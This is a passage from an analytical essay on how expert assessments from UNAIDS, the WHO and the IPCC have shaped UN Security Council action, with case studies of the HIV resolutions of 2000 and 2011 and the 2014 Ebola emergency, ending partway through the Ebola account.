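# Scientific assessments and the UN Security Council: WHO declarations, IPCC reports and AI panels

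## What the Security Council must decide, and what science can tell it

The United Nations Security Council is the UN organ with primary responsibility for international peace and security, and its decisions can bind every member state. Its founders in 1945 were mainly concerned with wars between states, but since 2000 the Council has also debated HIV, Ebola, COVID-19 and global warming as dangers to peace. In these debates its members have relied on expert bodies. The World Health Organization (WHO) is the UN's health agency, and its head can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published climate research for governments. Artificial intelligence now has similar expert bodies: the International AI Safety Report, a review of general-purpose AI that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, and the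 Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the UN General Assembly appointed. Whether governments could use AI findings in the Council as they have used findings on disease and climate depends first on what the Council has the power to decide and how much of that decision science can settle.

### Who votes, and what the Council produces

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, five each year. In 2026 the elected members are Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. According to UN Geneva's *Kyrgyzstan wins seat on UN Security Council for first time ever* (2026), Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia leave at the end of the year, and Austria, Kyrgyzstan,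 Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, and Zimbabwe replace them.

A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. Such a vote against is called a veto, although the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, does not use the word. A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, and the text still passes if it has nine votes. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet after every veto, but this does not oblige anyone to reverse it. Many blocked texts never reach a vote, because their sponsors drop them when a permanent member threatens a veto or when they expect one. *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), published by Security Council Report, an independent organisation in New York that follows the Council's work, calls this the "hidden" or "pocket" veto.

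The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, so nine votes are enough to put an item on the agenda or invite a speaker. A permanent member can therefore block a resolution about a danger, but it cannot by itself stop an expert from briefing the Council on it.

What comes out of the Council ranges from a recorded conversation to an order that every state must obey.

| Output | Agreement it needs | Standing |
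|---|---|---|
| Arria-formula meeting (an informal session with outside speakers) | One member's invitation | No official written record |
| Briefing, debate or open debate | No agreed text; nine votes settle a dispute over the agenda | Public record, no decision |
| Press statement | All fifteen members | Not a decision |
| Presidential statement | All fifteen members | Formal decision, with less weight than a resolution |
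| Resolution | Nine votes, no permanent member against | Formal decision, binding where the wording makes it so |

Under these rules, a weaker text is not always easier to get, because any elected member can hold up a presidential statement, while a resolution can pass over the objections of several. Consensus has become scarce. The Council adopted 44 resolutions and eight presidential statements in 2025, by the count the United Nations gave the General Assembly. Presidential statements averaged 22 a year between 2011 and 2020, according to Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast*. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* records that output of every kind fell again in the first half of 2026 compared with the same months of 2025. Expert bodies therefore have fewer Council texts in which their findings could appear than they had a decade ago, for reasons unrelated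 to the findings.

Lawyers disagree about how much the format of a text matters. Sievers and Daws (2019), in *Understanding Notes by the President as "decisions" of the Security Council*, point out that the Charter never uses the word "resolution", only "decisions", and they count presidential statements among these. Legal force depends more on wording. As a rule of thumb, Article 25 of the Charter obliges states to carry out what the Council "decides", while what it "calls upon" them to do is a recommendation. But in its 1971 opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia, the International Court of Justice held that one must look at the terms of each resolution, the discussions that led to it and the Charter provisions behind it. "Chapter VII resolution", the usual shorthand for a binding one, is a little loose, because a text under Chapter VII (the part of the Charter on enforcement) can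 bind states in one paragraph and only urge them in the next.

### Two articles, and no standard of proof

The Security Council's strongest powers depend on Article 39 of the United Nations Charter, under which it determines "the existence of any threat to the peace", a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then take measures short of force under Article 41, such as sanctions, the interruption of trade, transport and communications, and the breaking of diplomatic relations. If it considers such measures inadequate, it can authorise force under Article 42.

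Article 34, in Chapter VI, is more modest. It allows the Council to investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to "international friction", to determine whether its continuance "is likely to endanger" international peace and security. The danger may still lie ahead, and the Council normally responds with a recommendation, since the chapter concerns the peaceful settlement of disputes.

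Neither article contains a standard of proof. The Council need not consult an expert body, publish its evidence or reach any stated degree of probability. Security Council Report calls an Article 39 finding "a political decision of the Council", and the members have used that freedom to extend the idea of a threat beyond war between states to internal conflicts, human rights violations, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and pandemics. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, a summary of Council practice, separates threats in a particular country from "generic" ones such as terrorist acts or the illicit trade in small arms. The legal study *Interpretation of Article 39* traces the generic kind to resolutions 1373 and 1540, on terrorism and on weapons of mass destruction, and maintains that the Charter's principles and its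 drafters' intentions limit the Council's discretion. These legal limits, however, would not oblige the Council to wait for a scientific consensus or to act on one.

When members want facts established, they can commission an inquiry. In 2013 they asked for a commission to investigate abuses in the Central African Republic, and in 2015 they set up a joint mechanism with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Both inquiries concerned past acts. The course of an epidemic or the climate some decades from now has to be forecast, and the Council has taken such forecasts from bodies that answer to others.

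Those bodies have no right to bring a matter to the Council. Under the Charter, a member state (Article 35), the General Assembly (Article 11) or the Secretary-General (Article 99) can do so. The Secretary-General may raise any matter that "in his opinion" may threaten peace. To put a scientific finding before the Council, the bodies need a state, the Assembly or the Secretary-General to raise it, or an invitation to speak.

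### How a danger becomes a security matter

If the Charter demands no proof, one may wonder why anybody brings science to the Council at all. The answer is that somebody has to win nine votes and avoid a veto. Securitization theory is an account of that kind of persuasion. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave it its standard form in 1998, and Allan (2017), in *Second Only to Nuclear War*, summarises it in the course of a study of climate politics. On this view a security problem is not simply there to be discovered; people make an issue into one by arguing for it. The theory has four working parts:

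- an actor, who declares that something is a threat;
- a referent object, the thing whose survival is supposedly at stake, which may be a state, a group with a shared identity or an ecosystem;
- an audience, which has to accept the claim;
- an exceptional measure, which the claim is meant to justify and which ordinary politics would not allow.

When a president tells the Council that an epidemic is about to bring down the government of a country just out of civil war, the president is the actor, the state is the referent object, the fifteen members are the audience, and the measure might be an emergency mission. The claim is only a "securitizing move", and securitization succeeds when the audience accepts it. The move has the best chance when its plot has an existential threat, a point of no return and a possible way out. Buzan and colleagues doubted that most environmental problems would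 be successfully securitized, because the harm lies in an "unspecified, relatively remote future". But they allowed that a move may still push an issue up the political agenda even if it fails to produce emergency measures.

The actor's standing matters. Buzan and colleagues touched on the idea that scientists can use their epistemic authority, the standing of people whom others believe because they know the subject, to turn something into a security matter, and Trine Villumsen Berling took it up in 2011. Allan accepts this but complains that neither work explains how or why scientists come to talk in the language of security. In *Expert-Led Securitization* (2020), Rubin and Baekkeskov study the 2009 influenza pandemic in Denmark and Sweden, and use the term for cases where experts dominate the administrative process that follows the first alarm. Their finding is about national health administrations.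 The Council has diplomats and no comparable body of experts to take over a decision from them, so the authority of science has to work indirectly there, through what states choose to do with it.

Allan's own case shows the limits of that authority. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences group under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the globe by 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. This is a hazard finding, meaning a statement by scientists about the size, speed or likely course of a danger. In 1988 a conference in Toronto described the possible consequences of climate change as "second only to a global nuclear war". No new estimate had appeared that would explain the change of tone, and the Charney figure held into the 1990s. Allan infers that scientists moved the issue up the agenda by stressing how uncertain and possibly catastrophic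 the future was, whereas the usual explanation is that they persuaded governments by reducing uncertainty. The inference rests on a close reading of texts from one episode, and Allan concedes that strong international action did not follow. Still, the timing fits the argument fairly well, since the conference helped bring about both the IPCC and the UN climate convention.

Even the Toronto phrase falls short of what the Council would need, because it compares the harm from warming with the harm from nuclear war without claiming that warming will set states, or groups within them, against one another. Establishing that security link requires different evidence, about how strong the government is, what the neighbours will do, and whether armed groups are ready to take advantage. Climate modellers and epidemiologists have no special competence in these matters, and a state can accept the hazard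 finding in full and still reject the link. Russia vetoed a draft resolution on climate and security in 2021 without having to deny that the planet is warming. When the Council found in resolution 2177 that the 2014 Ebola outbreak threatened peace, it made a judgement that could not be derived from case counts.

### What makes an assessment influential

Some assessments nevertheless influence decisions much more than others. The most widely used explanation comes from research on the environment and development. Cash, Clark and colleagues argue in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) and *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that information influences decisions when its users see it as salient, credible and legitimate at the same time.

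Salience is relevance to the choices the user faces. Information lacks it if it comes too early, too late or at the wrong scale. Their example is the Global Biodiversity Assessment. The parties to the biodiversity convention had little interest in the questions its assessors were asking, and largely ignored it. Similarly, an assessment that does not address peace and conflict is less salient to the Council, however good the science.

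Information is credible to users when they find it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Most users, including diplomats, cannot check this themselves, so they judge by the process that produced the information, the people who took part and the organisation's past record.

An assessment has legitimacy when its users think the process was fair and unbiased and gave due regard to the interests and views of those it affects. An accurate assessment can still lack legitimacy. The IPCC's founders took care to make it credible through peer review and the vetting of participants, but early on developing countries began to ask why so few of their scientists were involved.

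Cash and colleagues treat each quality as a threshold, so plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another. They also find that improving one quality can weaken another. Involving decision makers helps scientists ask useful questions, but it can make the answers look politically influenced. Excluding them protects credibility but may make the result irrelevant. Any panel faces this trade-off if governments choose its members or approve its text.

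Applying the framework to the Security Council requires some caution, because it is based on cases from water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasts in the Pacific and southern Africa, and North Atlantic fisheries. The users in those cases mostly wanted to know what to do, whereas a Council member may already know what it wants to do and look for an assessment that supports it. The principle that the three qualities exist only in the eyes of a particular audience does apply strongly to the Council. Each of its fifteen members is a separate audience, and because of the veto, the permanent member that finds an assessment least fair or least relevant can outweigh the other fourteen.

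### Three tests of influence

If the Council acts a month after an expert body raises an alarm, the alarm may still have made no difference. One can ask three questions about each case to tell influence from coincidence.

Whether the Council cited the assessment is the easiest thing to check, because resolutions, presidential statements and the verbatim records of open meetings are public. It is also the weakest evidence of influence, because drafters can cite a respected body in a text whose substance they have already agreed. A missing citation proves little either, since members do much of their bargaining in closed consultations that leave no formal record.

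An assessment can have influenced a decision only if it came first, and early enough for the drafters to use it. If Council members had called a meeting or circulated a draft before the experts reported, the assessment can at most have hastened or strengthened a decision that was already under way.

The most important test is whether any state's position depended on the assessment, but the record seldom allows a firm answer. The best evidence would be a state that resisted action, then changed its vote or dropped an objection, and gave the assessment as its reason. Without that, one can compare what a delegation said in debates before and after the assessment, or compare successive drafts where these have become public. Drafting practice makes changes of position harder to find. According to Security Council Report, France, the United Kingdom and the United States commonly agree a text among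 themselves, negotiate it next with China and Russia, and show it to the elected members last, often close to the vote. A change of mind in the early rounds may therefore leave no public trace, and the same may be true of a draft stopped by a pocket veto.

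## HIV in 2000: a resolution built on estimates

AIDS was the first disease that the Security Council debated as a danger to peace. On 10 January 2000 Al Gore, then US Vice-President, chaired a meeting on its impact in Africa with more than 40 speakers, and on 17 July the Council adopted resolution 1308. Untreated HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, destroys the immune system over roughly a decade and produces few symptoms for most of that time. Most people who carried it in 2000 had never been tested, so nobody could count them directly. Governments worked with estimates of how many people, and how many soldiers, had the virus, and had to guess how infections on that scale would affect the stability of states.

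### The figures in circulation

The global totals came from the WHO and UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on HIV/AIDS launched in 1996. In countries where the virus had spread through the general population, they relied on selected clinics for pregnant women, where health workers ran anonymous HIV tests on blood left over from other tests. Epidemiologists treated the share of pregnant women with the virus as an estimate of the share of all adults aged 15 to 49, men included, and fitted a curve through the results from successive years. They multiplied that share by the adult population to estimate the number of adults living with HIV, and used an assumption about how long those adults survived to estimate new infections and deaths. Where the virus circulated mainly among people who injected drugs or sold sex, UNAIDS instead estimated the size of each group and its infection rate.

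US intelligence analysts used these totals in a joint estimate. Its public version, the National Intelligence Council's *The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United States* (January 2000), put the number of people living with HIV in 1998 at 33.4 million and warned that it could approach 40 million by the end of 2000. The analysts told readers to treat all such data as a rough guide to trends, because the WHO often had to extrapolate from small samples. But they had some reason to expect the true numbers to be worse. A 1996 World Bank and WHO model had projected that AIDS deaths would peak at 1.7 million a year in 2006, and AIDS had already killed 2.3 million people in 1998.

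The analysts had much less evidence that disease leads to instability. They called the relationship "indirect but real" and cited a study in which infant mortality, used as a measure of general quality of life, correlated strongly with political instability. That correlation may reflect poverty and bad government as much as disease, and infant mortality leaves out most AIDS deaths, which are among adults. The analysts conceded that infection rates were difficult to connect directly with performance in battle, but reasoned that an army losing its officers and specialists was bound to deteriorate.

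That argument depended on infection rates among soldiers, for which there was the least evidence. Apart from the US estimate, the main source was a short UNAIDS briefing, *AIDS and the military* (1998). Much of the argument relied on four figures.

| Figure | Where it appeared | What stood behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Infection 2 to 5 times higher in armies than among civilians | UNAIDS | All sexually transmitted diseases in peacetime, not HIV alone; no study named |
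| HIV 3 to 4 times higher in armies | UNAIDS | Zimbabwe (a 1995 estimate) and Cameroon |
| 20 to 40% of soldiers in sub-Saharan Africa with HIV | Canada's speech to the Council, 10 January 2000 | Reports from defence ministries that Canada did not name |
| 40 to 60% of soldiers in Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo with HIV | National Intelligence Council | US military medical intelligence, 1999; no survey named |

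UNAIDS printed the first figure next to the HIV figures, so a hurried reader could easily mistake it for one of them. Better data probably existed, because 58 of the 62 armed forces that answered a survey in 1995 and 1996 tested for HIV in some form. Few governments published the results.

No infection rate was available for UN peacekeepers, but UNAIDS had evidence about their behaviour. During a five-month tour in Cambodia, 45% of Dutch sailors and marines had sexual contact with sex workers or other local people. A French army doctor quoted in the same briefing reported that overseas tours multiplied a soldier's risk of infection by five. These findings made it plausible that peacekeepers were catching and spreading the virus, but did not show how often.

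### From the January debate to the July text

Secretary-General Kofi Annan told the January meeting that AIDS had killed about ten times as many people in Africa in the previous year as armed conflict, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Debate on Impact of AIDS on Peace and Security* (2000). *Statement of Dr Peter Piot, Executive Director of UNAIDS* (2000) put the 1998 deaths at 2.2 million from AIDS and 200,000 from armed conflict. Like the phrase from Toronto about climate and nuclear war, these figures compared two harms, and they left open whether AIDS would cause fighting. Annan argued that the epidemic would overwhelm health services, orphan millions of children and kill teachers and officials. The resulting economic and social crises would threaten political stability and, in countries already unstable, lead to more conflict. Neither man named a country where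 this whole sequence had already happened.

A few speakers had doubts. Zimbabwe's health minister, Timothy Stamps, observed that his country's 8,000 or so voluntary blood donors had much lower infection rates than the official picture implied, and that the rates were falling. Donors are a poor sample of the population, because services discourage people at high risk from giving blood, but Stamps had identified the weak point, which was how far one could generalise from the people who happened to be tested. Namibia's minister, Libertine Amathila, said that HIV was outside the Council's purview. On this view, the Council could do most about AIDS by ending wars, so that governments could spend their money on health.

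The United States wanted a resolution on AIDS. Its ambassador, Richard Holbrooke, later recalled that Security Council members had questioned in January whether they could discuss AIDS in the chamber, and in March whether they could mention it in a preamble. That spring the US delegation told the UN's Economic and Social Council that it would not vote for future peacekeeping resolutions that ignored AIDS (United Nations, 2000). On 11 July the countries that supply troops discussed the draft, and six days later all fifteen Security Council members voted for it.

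The claim about security sits in the preamble to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1308 (2000)* (2000), where the Council stressed that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". The sentence is doubly conditional. The epidemic has to go unchecked, and even then it only "may" pose a risk, and a risk to stability and security is a good deal less than the "threat to the peace" that Article 39 requires. In the operative paragraphs the Council:

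- expressed concern about the damage HIV could do to the health of peacekeepers;
- encouraged "interested" states to consider long-term programmes of education, voluntary and confidential testing, counselling and treatment for personnel they send on missions;
- asked the Secretary-General to extend training on prevention for peacekeepers;
- encouraged UNAIDS to develop its profiles of national policies, and expressed interest in more discussion of access to treatment.

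The Council's resolution made no finding of a threat, imposed no duty on states and provided no money. Piot told the meeting that the draft urged all member states to introduce voluntary testing in their forces, which was noticeably stronger than the members' actual wording.

The Council cited UNAIDS in the resolution as an agency doing useful work, but did not cite its epidemiological estimates. It took note of a UNAIDS report of 5 July, which summarised follow-up to the January meeting. The resolution contains no infection rate for any country or army and no global total, and it does not mention the US intelligence estimate.

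UNAIDS was publishing global totals well before the Security Council's January debate. The public version of the US estimate came after the debate, since its preface cites the debate as a measure of international concern, though American officials may have read the classified version earlier. There was no earlier scientific assessment of the link between HIV and security. UNAIDS co-sponsored expert meetings for the Council on Foreign Relations study *HIV and National Security: Where Are the Links?* (2005), but that project began in March 2004.

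It is harder to say whether any state's position depended on the evidence, but the open record gives little sign that it did. According to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *4172nd meeting* (2000), Holbrooke's concern about peacekeepers went back to a private visit to Cambodia in 1992, after which he wrote to the head of the UN mission there. Namibia repeated in July that the epidemic did not fall directly within the Council's purview, but voted for the resolution. Holbrooke took care to address the obstacle of sovereignty, assuring colleagues that the draft did not infringe it and that the Council could not compel states to test their troops. Piot opposed compulsory testing on the grounds that it drives the epidemic underground. The word "voluntary" in the text satisfied both men, so one cannot tell whether it was included because of medical advice or diplomatic caution.

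### The 2007 revision

In November 2007 UNAIDS and the WHO cut their estimate of the number of people living with HIV in 2006 from 39.5 million to 32.7 million. The largest change was in India, where the estimate fell from 5.7 million to 2.5 million after the government added many surveillance sites and a national household survey. India and five African countries (Angola, Kenya, Mozambique, Nigeria and Zimbabwe) accounted for about 70% of the reduction.

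In Africa the correction came largely from household surveys, which tested men as well as women in a random sample of homes. These usually found less HIV than the antenatal clinics had. The clinics used for surveillance were mostly in or near towns, where infection was more common, and pregnant women have all had unprotected sex, unlike some other adults. UNAIDS had estimated that 15% of adults in Kenya were living with HIV at the end of 2001, but a household survey in 2003 found 6.7%. Household surveys have their own bias, because some people refuse the test or are away from home, and those people may be more likely to have the virus. UNAIDS therefore kept the clinic data and used the surveys to adjust it.

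The models' assumed survival time without treatment also rose, from nine years to about eleven, after researchers followed infected people in Africa. When people live longer with the virus, fewer new infections are needed each year to account for the same number of infected people, so the estimates of new infections and deaths fell too.

James Chin, an epidemiologist who had worked on the WHO's early estimates, had accused UNAIDS of keeping its numbers high for the sake of advocacy. The overestimate is consistent with his charge, but earlier models had produced underestimates, and better surveys explain most of the change without any bad faith. The revised series puts the world total for 2001 at about 29 million, roughly a quarter below what the US analysts had feared for the end of 2000. The error was large, but a figure of 29 million would not have undermined any delegate's case in July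 2000.

### Does HIV endanger states, or war spread HIV?

In Resolution 1308, the Council made two causal claims. It said in conditional terms that the epidemic could endanger stability, and it stated as fact that violence and instability make the epidemic worse. The second claim is much easier to test, because one can compare infection rates in places with and without war, and such comparisons have given it little support.

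In 2007 Paul Spiegel, an epidemiologist at the UN refugee agency, and colleagues published a systematic review in *The Lancet* of seven countries affected by conflict: Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Rwanda, Sierra Leone, Somalia, southern Sudan and Uganda. Of 295 articles matching the search, 65 had original data on HIV prevalence in these countries. The review found no rise in prevalence during conflict. It also compared 12 groups of refugee camps with surrounding communities, and prevalence was lower in nine of the groups, similar in two and higher in one. Sierra Leone is the clearest case. After years of civil war, 0.9% of its people had HIV in 2002, while in neighbouring Guinea, which was not at war, the rate ranged from 2.1 to 3.7% by region, according to *HIV/AIDS, conflict and security in Africa* (2008).

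Nobody has firmly explained this, though one suggestion is that war closes roads and markets and so keeps infected and uninfected people apart. The finding is about whole populations and does not show that individuals are in less danger. Piot had told the Council of a study in which 17% of women who were HIV-negative before being raped became infected. A 2008 paper, *Widespread rape does not directly appear to increase the overall HIV prevalence*, is compatible with that, because even in a brutal war the victims may be too small a part of the population to change the national rate. The data from war zones are also poor. *HIV Incidence Prior to, during, and after Violent Conflict* (2015), which covers 36 African countries, still treats the question as unsettled.

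The claims about armies were also poorly supported. UNAIDS itself commissioned a review of the evidence, *HIV/AIDS and security*, in which Barnett and Prins (2006) reported that the evidence was strikingly patchy and that people had over-interpreted it "in the rush to respond to a perceived threat". The military figures in the table above support this finding, since they trace back to unnamed ministries, an intelligence agency or a single old estimate.

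Whiteside, de Waal and Gebre-Tensae (2006), in *AIDS, security and the military in Africa*, examined four accepted beliefs and concluded that each needed substantial revision. Soldiers do not necessarily have higher HIV rates than civilians, because the rate depends on whom the army recruits, where it posts them, how far the national epidemic has gone and what commanders do about it. In Ethiopia, for example, Abebe and colleagues (2003) reported that 7.2% of urban men and 3.8% of rural men had the virus among some 72,000 male army recruits, so an army recruited from the countryside starts out with a lower rate than one recruited from towns. Whiteside and colleagues also judged that armies in general could withstand the epidemic, although it might have damaged a few, and that there was little evidence that war spread the virus. They wrote that the idea that AIDS could disrupt national or international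 security "remains speculative", but they did not show that it was false.

### The defence of the security framing, and Elbe's dilemma

Some later evidence supported those who took the security link seriously. HIV prevalence was 9.4% in the Kenyan armed forces in 2005, against 6.4% in the country as a whole, and about 40% in Botswana's forces, against 30% nationally. Several African armies also acknowledged that AIDS caused more than half of deaths in service. However, these gaps in prevalence are much smaller than the multiples estimated in 1998, and a fair comparison would be with civilians of the same age and sex. Soldiers are mostly young adults, who rarely die of other causes in peacetime, so a high share of deaths from AIDS is weaker evidence than it seems about whether an army can fight.

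A better answer is that the Council qualified its warning with the words "if unchecked", and the epidemic did not go unchecked. By the end of 2010 some 6.6 million people in poorer countries were taking antiretroviral drugs, which hardly any of them could have obtained in 2000. The states that analysts had feared for did not collapse, and a defender of the warning can say that treatment is the reason. No one can refute this, because no one can observe what would have happened without the drugs. For the same reason, it cannot count as evidence that the warning was right.

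Others linked HIV to the aftermath of war instead. The AIDS, Security and Conflict Initiative, which de Waal helped to found, devoted part of its report to the period after a war ends, when health services have gaps and fighters are going home. In a 2011 concept paper for the Council, Gabon also argued that new infections rise after conflicts. This claim is more modest and fits the low rates in wartime, since roads reopen when the fighting stops.

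Even if the link is weak, the security label may have been worth using. *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* (2006), by the political scientist Stefan Elbe, examines this question using the theory of how issues become security threats. Elbe argued that security language attracts the attention of heads of government and releases money that health ministers cannot obtain. But it can also bring in armies and intelligence services, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. It can easily lead people to see those who carry the virus as the threat, after years of work to reduce the stigma. And if AIDS matters because it weakens the state, soldiers and officials have the first claim on treatment. Elbe wanted advocates to keep these dangers in mind when they used security language, rather than abandon it.

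The evidence on the Council's involvement is mixed. Piot, who had good reason to worry about stigma, called its deliberations "enormously helpful" in a January 2001 report by the US government's International Information Programs. In July 2000 he had estimated that Africa alone needed $3 billion a year, almost ten times what donors and governments were then spending. Within three years, the Global Fund and a $15 billion American programme existed. But activists, falling drug prices and a special session of the General Assembly in 2001 also encouraged more spending, and nobody has isolated the Council's contribution.

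About 80% of the armed forces that screened recruits for HIV were rejecting those who tested positive well before the Council took an interest, so it did not invent the practice. Holbrooke did recommend to the Council the US system of testing every soldier going abroad and keeping those with the virus at home. The resolution's insistence on voluntary and confidential testing partly addressed the worry that Elbe published six years later. The security label was also contested in Washington. Singer (2002), who argued that AIDS did raise the risk of war, records that the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, rejected the Clinton administration's declaration in April 2000 that the disease was a security threat and accused the president of courting "certain groups".

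### Resolution 1983

The Council returned to the subject on 7 June 2011, with Gabon's president, Ali Bongo Ondimba, in the chair, and unanimously adopted resolution 1983. The new resolution still focused on peacekeeping, kept testing voluntary and confidential, and was again worded as encouragement and requests. It went further than the 2000 resolution by encouraging missions to include HIV prevention, treatment and care in their work with local people, such as disarming fighters or helping to rebuild a police force. It also linked this work to preventing sexual violence in war.

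Resolution 1983 (2011) dropped the sentence about a pandemic that might "pose a risk to stability and security". It instead recognised HIV as a formidable challenge to the "development, progress and stability of societies", which is the language of development policy. It kept the claim that conflict worsens the epidemic, softened to "can exacerbate". Near the top, it added hazard figures that the 2000 resolution had lacked: more than 60 million people infected since the epidemic began and more than 25 million dead. The UN's press release, *Unanimously Adopting 1983 (2011), Security Council Encourages Inclusion of HIV Prevention, Treatment* (2011), opens by describing HIV as a "threat to international peace and security", a finding the Council had not made in either resolution.

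The new wording fits the research of the intervening years, which came early enough to influence it. The third test is again inconclusive, because neither Gabon's paper, as the UN summarised it, nor the UNAIDS speech explains the deletion. In that speech, *Why a new Security Council resolution on AIDS is important*, Piot's successor, Sidibé (2011), maintained that states "were right to recognize AIDS as a potential threat" but conceded that the risk was "far more nuanced than we thought in 2000". Russia welcomed the Council's work on the condition that it stayed with peacekeeping and post-conflict situations. Gabon's paper reported that illness had overtaken accidents and attacks as the leading cause of death among peacekeepers since 2000, except in the year of the Haiti earthquake. It was still unknown how many of those deaths were due to HIV.

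## Ebola in 2014: a WHO declaration and a finding of a threat to peace

When the Council debated AIDS in 2000, the WHO had no general power to declare an epidemic an international emergency. The International Health Regulations (2005), the treaty rules on diseases that cross borders, gave it that power when they came into force in June 2007. On 8 August 2014 Margaret Chan, the WHO's Director-General, declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a public health emergency of international concern. Forty-one days later the Council found that the outbreak threatened international peace and security, which it had not said about HIV. Three events between those dates explain more of the Council's decision than the declaration does, although the sequence suggests that the declaration led to the finding. Liberian security forces fired live rounds in a quarantined slum, three presidents appealed to the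 UN, and the United States decided to send soldiers.

### How the WHO declares an emergency

The procedure begins in the country where the disease appears. WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* requires a government to assess a public health event on its territory with a flowchart built around four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
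- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. Governments must report even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza, without going through the questions. Ebola is on a second list of diseases that governments must always assess using the questions. The WHO can also follow up reports from doctors, charities or newspapers, but it has to ask the government concerned to verify them.

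Before deciding whether a notified event is a PHEIC, the Director-General consults the affected government, whose agreement is not essential, and convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts. An affected state should nominate at least one member. The committee advises whether the event meets the legal definition of a PHEIC. According to a WHO briefing, the event must be extraordinary, put the health of other states at risk through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The Director-General then decides, and may depart from the committee's advice. Governments have 24 hours to notify, but the Regulations set no deadline for the Director-General.

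A declaration gives the WHO one power, to issue "temporary recommendations" on how to control the spread. Gian Luca Burci, then the WHO's legal counsel, and his colleague Quirin explain in *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations* (2014) that these recommendations do not bind states, but that a state imposing stricter measures has to justify them. Amendments that the WHO (2024) sent to governments ten years later put a graver category, the "pandemic emergency", above the PHEIC.

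Neither the four questions nor the three criteria mention peace, conflict or the stability of governments. The preamble to the WHO's constitution calls health fundamental to peace and security, but the Director-General does not have to find that a disease might cause unrest, and the committee's experts have no particular qualifications to judge whether it might. A declaration is therefore a finding that a hazard exists, with a call for cooperation. The WHO had made two declarations before Ebola, for influenza in 2009 and polio in May 2014, and the Council did not find a threat to peace in either case.

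### Nineteen weeks from notification to declaration

The outbreak began in Guinea in late 2013, and the WHO was notified in March 2014, when Guinea had 49 cases. On 31 March Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran much of the early treatment, called the epidemic unprecedented because the cases were so widely scattered. A WHO spokesman publicly disagreed the next day. On 20 June MSF declared the epidemic "totally out of control". MSF expected it to become the worst Ebola outbreak on record, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Meeting and Resolution on Ebola Crisis* (2014).

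Said Djinnit, the head of the UN's regional office, mentioned Ebola to the Council on 8 July. Members responded with a press statement on several West African matters that expressed "deep concern" about the disease and asked for prompt assistance. Security Council Report's *October 2014 Monthly Forecast* (2014) judged that most governments still regarded Ebola as a health crisis at that point.

Chan's Emergency Committee met by teleconference on 6 and 7 August. ReliefWeb's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak an international emergency* records that officials from Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Nigeria described what they were doing and where the response was failing. The members agreed unanimously that the outbreak met the definition of an international emergency. Chan declared the emergency on 8 August, seven weeks after MSF's June warning, and recommended that states not impose general bans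 on travel or trade.

In July 2015 the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, an independent group chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, judged the delay unjustifiable. Experienced WHO staff had sent warnings from the field in May and June, but the organisation's leaders either did not receive them or did not recognise their importance. The panel concluded that the WHO lacked both the capacity and the culture to run an emergency operation. It also proposed an intermediate level of alert, to give a Director-General an option between declaring a full emergency and issuing no alert.

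Internal emails that the Associated Press published in March 2015 suggest another reason for the delay. In June, WHO officials had worried that a declaration would anger the affected governments and damage their economies. The economic worry was reasonable. The Stocking panel found that nearly a quarter of member states went beyond the WHO's travel advice, and Burci and Quirin describe compliance as uneven, especially on closed borders and suspended flights. But if officials weigh such consequences, the date of a declaration reflects when the Director-General thought it wise to speak, which may be well after the evidence first met the criteria. MSF, which did not have to consider diplomacy or trade, had reached much the same view of the hazard in June.

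### Liberia brings the epidemic to the Council

In mid-August, after the WHO declaration, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon still recommended that UNMIL, the peacekeeping mission in Liberia, continue to reduce its numbers on schedule. On 16 August protesters in the capital, Monrovia, overran an isolation centre, and 17 patients escaped. The government then quarantined West Point, a slum of about 70,000 people. On 20 August residents clashed with security forces, who used tear gas and live ammunition. A boy died and three other civilians were hurt. On 28 August Ban reversed his recommendation and asked the Council to keep UNMIL at its existing strength for three more months.

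The next day the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wrote to Ban to complain that other governments' travel restrictions, together with cancelled flights and shipping, amounted to "virtual economic sanctions and trade embargos". They asked for urgent international intervention and a UN resolution on a comprehensive response.

The Council also had to consider its own peacekeepers in Liberia. On 4 September it met the countries that supplied soldiers and police to the UN mission there, UNMIL, some of which had raised the possibility of withdrawing them. On 9 September Ban's envoy to Liberia, Karin Landgren, called the epidemic the gravest threat to the country since its civil war. Liberia's defence minister, Brownie Samukai, warned the Council that the nation's existence was "seriously threatened". The O'Neill Institute's *A United Nations Security Council Resolution is Essential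 to Preventing the Threat* (2014) quoted his warning.

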